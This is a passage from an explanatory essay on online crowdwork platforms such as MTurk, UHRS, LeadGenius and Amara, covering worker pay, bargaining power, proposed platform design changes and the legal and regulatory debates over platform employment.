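The promise had the opposite effect. Among workers with no bonus, those who were sure of their 50 cents found 1.5 fewer typos than those who were not. Fear of rejection was apparently already making people work harder. Suri's remark therefore needs the qualification, also in the seminar notes, that workers had a reason to do well enough for approval but no reason to do better.

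Requesters' power to reject work has been criticized because they could use it to avoid paying for good answers, but it also seems to have made workers more careful. Among workers who had to earn their bonus, however, guaranteeing their basic pay made no significant difference. A requester could perhaps guarantee basic pay and still get careful work by offering a bonus for accuracy.

Ho and colleagues also offer an explanation for the earlier experiments in which higher pay did not help. Some used tasks so easy that people did them well for very little pay. In others, workers may have learned from the instructions how much effort was enough. Small bonuses had little or no effect, but the benefit of larger ones is also limited. In an MTurk test by Nur Kaynar and Auyon Siddiq, described in UCLA Anderson Review, a bonus improved quality, but the effect leveled off at a fairly low amount.

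Whether bonuses help also depends on the task. Ho and colleagues tried four tasks and found that bonuses helped only on those they call effort-responsive, where workers who spent more time also did better work. A proofreader can catch more errors by rereading the article, but someone who has looked up "camelback" and examined the picture gains little by looking longer.

Suri told the seminar that he suspected most tasks on MTurk were not effort-responsive. If he is right, higher pay would often not improve the work, even from capable workers with every incentive to do well.

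### A platform where workers name their price

On another platform, workers seem to have kept much more of the value of their work. In *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, Stanton and Thomas (2025) studied a large site for remote jobs such as web development and administrative support, where workers apply for jobs and name their own hourly rates. The study uses records of about 170,000 job postings from January 2008 to June 2010, including the rates applicants asked for and whom the buyer hired.

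Stanton and Thomas estimated how much buyers' hiring decisions depended on price, and used this to estimate how far applicants could raise their rates. Hired workers charged an average of 28 percent more than their time and effort were worth to them, and gained $1.97 an hour. Buyers gained $2.27 an hour compared with not hiring on the site, so workers received 46 percent of the combined gain.

These records are old, so Stanton and Thomas also surveyed 113 workers in 2023. The 84 who answered a question about their last hourly job reported earning, on average, 24 percent more than the lowest rate they would have accepted beforehand. The difference was 16 percent when they considered the lowest rate they would have accepted had they known what the job would involve.

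Searching was costly here too, as only 8 percent of applicants were ever hired during the period. If each application took five minutes, subtracting the value of that time reduces workers' total gain from $4.52 million to $1.90 million.

Workers' power to set prices also had limits, because buyers could leave. Stanton and Thomas estimate that a 10 percent tax on hiring would cut experienced buyers' job postings by 67 percent and workers' total gain by 59 percent, or 37 percent if workers received the tax revenue.

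The 46 percent is the workers' share of the gain from trade, while the 9 percent from the monopsony formula is pay as a share of what the work is worth to the requester, so the two are not directly comparable. But we can also use the monopsony model to calculate the workers' share of the gain. With an elasticity of 0.1, the people who label couches for 5 cents would, on average, have done it for less than half a cent. They gain about 4.5 cents per label and the company gains 50, so the workers' share is about 8 percent, still far below 46 percent.

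Bidding may explain part of the difference. The average buyer on Stanton and Thomas's platform considers only 18 applicants and sees them as quite different, so an applicant can ask for a little more and still get the job. On MTurk, the requester set the price and workers had trouble comparing their options. In both markets, the side that set the price could take advantage of the other side's limited search.

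But the platforms differ in other ways. Hired workers on Stanton and Thomas's platform billed an average of 71 hours per job. They had profiles that showed their skills and past work, they could rate buyers, and the platform guaranteed payment for the hours they billed. Stanton and Thomas attribute workers' gains to differences between workers and to buyers' limited search. Their data come only from jobs on which workers bid.

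For simple labels, bidding might even lower pay. A search company has little reason to prefer one competent person's couch label to another's, so workers would compete mainly on price. The brick experiment suggests some would bid close to nothing. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning workers to two groups and offering both the same tasks, one at a posted price and the other through bids.

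## LeadGenius, Amara and the design changes Suri proposes

Unlike MTurk and UHRS, LeadGenius and Amara put workers in teams and assigned them work. Gray and Suri present both as evidence that companies can organize on-demand labor better. Suri has also proposed changes to open markets like MTurk, some with co-authors and some on his own in interviews.

### Shifts and managers at LeadGenius

LeadGenius, formerly MobileWorks, finds sales leads for other businesses. When a client wants to sell in a new market, LeadGenius's workers, whom it calls researchers, look up which companies operate there and who makes their buying decisions.

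LeadGenius workers work scheduled shifts in teams. According to Gray and colleagues, they can chat live with others on the same tasks and reach a junior manager throughout the shift. Junior managers and team leaders check the team's work and answer questions, and LeadGenius pays them for the time this takes. MTurk workers did this for each other for free. Anand, a student in Chennai, learned the site from his friend Raja and kept Raja's handwritten list of keyboard shortcuts by his desk.

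LeadGenius pays by the hour, with a minimum wage. Gray and Suri report that new hires start on a 90-day trial. Those who pass must stay connected to their teams for at least 20 hours a week, and those who consistently arrive on time get an automatic 8 percent raise. Under hourly pay, the company also pays for the time workers spend figuring out confusing tasks, whereas Justin earned nothing for the time he spent finding out what a camelback couch was.

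Twenty hours is more than Kala could usually find on UHRS, and LeadGenius can ask for it only if its clients supply enough work. Some people also can't commit to that many hours. Lalitha, a mother of two in Hyderabad, left a call center job after she married and later joined LeadGenius because she could work part-time from home. She did well, and the company offered to promote her to junior manager. She declined because junior managers had to work nights and weekends, and she put caring for her children first. The paid mentoring that made LeadGenius easier for new workers therefore depended on people with freer schedules than hers.

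Danelle, who had finished the coursework and exams for a doctorate in biochemistry, did online tasks for LeadGenius in its early days. After a round of investment, the company hired her as office manager, and she moved her family to Berkeley, California. She calls LeadGenius an incredible and inclusive workplace, but she speaks as a full-time employee at its main office. Almost three-quarters of the company's online workers also used at least one other platform, and more than 60 percent needed another source of income besides LeadGenius to cover their basic needs.

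### Volunteers and paid translators at Amara

Amara captions and translates video. Volunteers use it to subtitle TED Talks, and its paid branch, Amara On Demand, serves clients that have included Netflix, according to Kingsley and colleagues. Amara gauges translators' skill with short captioning exercises, then puts people of similar ability in small teams with a lead translator.

Carmela, a 30-year-old choreographer in Chicago, began by subtitling TED Talks for practice and moved to paid work when Amara started to offer it. She could earn more in less time by promoting products at corporate events, but Amara let her work wherever her dancing took her. Virginia, who has a master's degree in global affairs, had struggled to find an entry-level job at an international organization. She became a project manager at Amara, where she translated between Spanish and English and practiced her Arabic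 and French. She told Gray and Suri it was "like being paid to go to language classes every day!"

Both women valued something besides money, so it is hard to judge Amara's pay from their satisfaction. Unpaid subtitling gave Carmela a way in, but Amara may also feel less pressure to raise its rates when volunteers will translate for free. Gray and Suri write in their guide that Amara points to "a possible future" in which workers negotiate wages and share profits, but this does not establish that Amara's translators already do either.

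Even though Amara used teams, roughly 10 to 20 percent of the people affiliated with it did 80 to 90 percent of the work, much the same pattern as on MTurk. The on-demand group grew from about 200 members to more than 3,000, but Amara paid an average of only 350 people a month, or about 12 percent of them. Some of the others may have wanted more work, and some may have lost interest.

Amara covered its costs from earned revenue for the first time in 2015. In *Amara and "Ghost Work"* (Tran, 2019), the organization welcomed the book *Ghost Work* and called the on-demand branch its "sustainability program". By December 2025, Amara was advertising AI captions and subtitles on its website alongside human transcription and translation, and still recruiting volunteers. Automatic captions could reduce the paid work or turn more of it into correcting the software's errors.

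### What a comparison of the four platforms can show

The table describes the platforms mainly as Gray and Suri's team found them between 2013 and 2019. "Unclear" means the practice is uncertain from the team's published findings.

| | Task allocation | Reputation | Payment | Worker communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | Workers search for tasks and claim them | Approval rate and Masters status | Per approved task, at a price the requester sets | No built-in tools; workers use outside forums |
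| UHRS | Workers claim tasks after a vendor gives them access | Unclear | Through the vendor; rates unclear | A discussion board for each vendor |
| LeadGenius | Company assigns tasks to teams on shifts | Managers check work; any lasting score unclear | Hourly, with a minimum wage and a raise for punctuality | Live chat with teammates and a junior manager |
| Amara | Organization forms teams after skill exercises | Entry exercises; later ratings unclear | Some volunteer and some earn money; rates unclear | Within teams that have a lead translator; tools unclear |

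The better conditions at LeadGenius and Amara may come as much from the kind of work as from the design. A sales researcher who learns what one client wants will do the next hundred leads faster, so LeadGenius benefits from training and keeping that person. A company that needs 300 couch labels only once gains very little from doing the same. LeadGenius could also let its workers talk freely because finding a sales contact together doesn't spoil the result.

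Gray and colleagues also reached these workers differently, relying on LeadGenius and Amara to circulate the survey through e-mails and newsletters. The team promised workers that managers would not see their answers, which should have encouraged frankness. But it had little way to reach people who had already quit and no longer read the newsletters. The surveys drew 188 people from LeadGenius and 168 from Amara.

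The two cases show that a platform can pay for mentoring, or put translators in teams, and stay in business for some years. Gray went further in a May 2019 GeekWire interview, saying the research gave "solid, empirical evidence" that platforms get better services when they meet workers' needs. She accepted that this raises operating costs in the short term, and the comparison can't show whether the improvement is worth the added cost.

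Experiments that keep the task the same are more useful here. Gray and colleagues describe one from 2009 in which workers typed out handwritten messages, left blanks for words they couldn't read, and passed the result to the next worker until the passage was right. Working in sequence reduced mistakes. In another study by Anand Kulkarni and colleagues, work improved when requesters could step in and communicate with workers as they worked. Both support letting people build on each other's work, though neither tested scheduled shifts, hourly pay or mentors.

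### Team tasks, independent labels and paid mentoring

Gray and colleagues propose that platforms divide tasks into two streams. In one, workers could collaborate openly. The other would hold tasks that need independent answers, and the platform would explain why independence matters, ban collaboration and look for people who broke the rule.

Training data would go in the second stream. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to bring LeadGenius's design to AI labeling, because the workers who label couches would be banned from talking to each other, while the sales researchers could chat. A platform could soften the ban by applying it only to talk about answers. Workers could still tell each other which requesters pay promptly or how to get a broken page to load.

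Another option is to collect independent answers first and let people talk afterward. In the couch example, three independent workers who are each right 80 percent of the time disagree on 48 percent of the pictures, or 144 out of 300. The majority is right on 80 percent of those. If the three then discuss only those pictures and get 95 percent of them right, the total number of wrong labels falls from about 31 to about 10. Paying each worker another five cents per discussion would add $21.60 to the original $45. The 95 percent is an assumption, and a confident worker might talk the others out of a correct answer, but the company could still check the original labels.

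The same paper's second proposal is to turn mentoring into paid tasks, as LeadGenius did. This would pay people like Raja for the teaching they did for free. A mother of two in Hyderabad, who may be the Lalitha described earlier and has the same pseudonym, told the researchers that crowdwork lacked "someone who could guide one clearly on how to work". Some workers also suggested meet-ups and certificates for good work, which would cost less than employing managers.

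It's less obvious who should pay the mentor on an open market. Half of MTurk's active workers left within six months, according to EAAMO Bridges, so a newcomer trained by one requester would often go on to work for others or leave the platform. The platform could spread the cost through its commission, but would then have to stop people from inventing questions to collect the fee. LeadGenius had less difficulty because its managers knew their teams and worked set hours.

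### Requester ratings, search and bargaining over pay

In the GeekWire interview, Suri says he wants platforms to show workers the reputation of requesters, invest seriously in search, attract more requesters with more kinds of task, and let workers bargain over wages. He aims to reduce what economists call frictions (the time and trouble it takes to match a worker with a job) and to balance power between workers and requesters.

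He said he had been surprised by how much of this trouble fell on workers, especially the need to watch constantly for good tasks. Requesters suffered from it too, telling the researchers that so many workers responded whenever they posted a task that it was hard to pick the most qualified.

Toxtli, Suri and Savage later measured the unpaid time in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021), using a browser plug-in to record what 100 MTurk workers did between and around their paid tasks. The workers spent a third of their time on things like managing payments and looking for work. Their median wage was $3.76 an hour excluding that time and $2.83 including it. UCLA Anderson Review describes a letter from legislators that cited an even lower median of $1.77 an hour. Better search could recover some of the lost time, but even if all of it disappeared, the median worker in the 2021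 study would have earned about half the US federal minimum wage.

Kingsley and colleagues suggest that workers should rate requesters on the platform itself and help decide what the ratings measure. They say workers lacked information about how often a requester rejected work, whether the requester answered messages, and the requester's payment history. A platform already has rejection rates in its records, so it could publish them without the volunteer reviewers Turkopticon had to rely on.

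Requesters could game such a rejection rate, most simply by abandoning an account with a bad record and opening a new one. Workers could protect themselves by avoiding requesters with no record, but this would also hurt honest newcomers, and Suri wants more requesters to join. A requester who attracts many cheats would also look unfair for rejecting them. Showing the number of tasks behind each rejection rate, and giving new requesters a small limit until they have a history, might reduce these problems but would make the platform somewhat less convenient.

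Kingsley and colleagues raise the idea of using a double auction to set pay. Workers state the lowest price they would accept, requesters state the highest they would pay, and the platform finds a price at which the number of willing workers equals the number of willing requesters. Suppose three requesters each want one label and would pay up to 55, 30 and 10 cents, while three workers would accept 4, 8 and 20 cents. At any price between 10 and 20 cents, two requesters want to buy and two workers want to sell. Both workers earn at least 10 cents, though they would have accepted 4 and 8.

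Now suppose there are four workers, who would accept 1, 2, 3 and 4 cents. All three requesters get their labels, and the price falls to between 3 and 4 cents. Gray and Suri warn that wages fall for everyone when the lowest-bidding worker wins.

Kingsley and colleagues considered letting requesters and workers negotiate over live chat, but doubted that it would scale, since a requester who needs hundreds of people can't haggle with each one. They pointed instead to Dynamo, a site researchers built for MTurk workers, where workers helped write guidelines on fair pay for academic requesters. Such guidelines can reach many requesters at once, but any requester can ignore them.

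A platform also needs a reason to make these changes. When someone at the 2017 seminar asked why Amazon didn't fix MTurk, the answer in the notes was that the site didn't make Amazon much money. Amazon valued it for solving its own problems, and let outsiders post tasks to keep a steady pool of workers available.

### Who counts as the employer

Kingsley and colleagues argue that US platforms also avoid offering training, collaboration tools and shared information for legal reasons, since these suggest that the platform is managing a workforce. A court might then treat it as an employer, with duties such as paying a minimum wage. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise against the features that would help workers most. Kingsley and colleagues expected many platforms to leave the market if the law made them employers, and feared that people who relied on the income would lose it.

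They cite a class action against CrowdFlower, a company that routed small tasks to online workers, as a sign of how unsettled the law was. Microsoft had faced this legal risk itself in the 1990s, when temporary workers who did much the same jobs as its permanent staff sued for the same benefits. In 2000, about 8,000 of them received a $97 million settlement, or roughly $12,000 each before costs. UHRS's vendors put another company between Microsoft and the people doing the tasks. Gray told GeekWire that Microsoft and Google now required their labor contractors to provide benefits such as paid leave and health care, but didn't say whether this applied to UHRS workers in India.

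Kingsley and colleagues want lawmakers to write new employment rules for online labor markets. They also suggest making platforms something like fiduciaries, who must act in the interest of everyone on the site. That duty would be hard to apply to a disputed rejection, where the requester and the worker want opposite things, unless the platform also had a fair way to decide who was right.

Gray and Suri's book ends with a longer list. According to a 2019 review by the legal scholar Matt Bodie in Jotwell, they call for:

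- tools that let workers communicate and collaborate
- reputations that workers can take to other platforms
- a shared "good work code" for platforms and their customers
- publicly provided benefits or a universal basic income
- a new legal definition of employment
- unions, or bodies like them, that match workers with jobs and handle grievances

Their guide adds penalties for employers who misclassify workers or fail to pay them.

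Portable reputations would have helped the MTurk workers who lost years of approvals when the site closed. They would do less for someone like Joseph, whose approvals belong to the man who rents him the account. A new platform would also have to decide how well a 99 percent approval rate for labeling pictures predicts the quality of a person's translations.

Unions would address workers' inability to appeal a rejection. But according to the seminar notes, MTurk workers had been wary of attempts to unionize them and felt the organizers weren't there to help. Gray and Suri also acknowledge that workers who share no workplace, hours or professional identity are hard to organize.

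Benefits that don't depend on an employer suit people who work on several platforms at once, and they remove the need to decide which platform owes what. Bodie complains that the book is too vague on that question. Gray and Suri say little about the new definition of employment except that it shouldn't center on full-time work. He thinks they should have started from the Fair Labor Standards Act, the US law on minimum wages and overtime, which defines employing someone to include "suffer or permit" them to work. That wording is broad enough to give online workers an argument that they are employees, though a court would still have to decide whether the platform or the requester permitted the work.

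Gray has put more weight on law than Suri did in his list of market remedies. At an online event with him in July 2020, she said, "This is not a market problem; this is a social problem" (Fordham Law News, *Ghosts in the Machine*, 2020).

### European and international rules

The European Union has since moved toward what they asked for. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until December 2, 2026 to put its rules into national law. It covers online work as well as work such as driving and delivery, if the platform uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

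Other parts of the directive apply to the self-employed too. A platform that uses an automated system to suspend an account or refuse payment must give its reasons in writing, and the worker can ask for a human to review the decision. Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact each other. MTurk's workers had no such channel, and no right to written reasons or a human review.

The directive protects people who work in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, so it would not help Kala in Bangalore or Joan in Houston. On MTurk, it would clearly cover an automatic suspension, but it may not cover a requester personally reading and rejecting a label, because that is not obviously an automated decision. For workers hired through intermediaries, as on UHRS, the directive requires governments to ensure the same level of protection.

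A treaty could reach further. In June 2025, members of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labor standards, backed a binding convention on platform work and scheduled a second round of negotiations for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so its value to Gray and Suri's interviewees would depend on whether India and the United States did.
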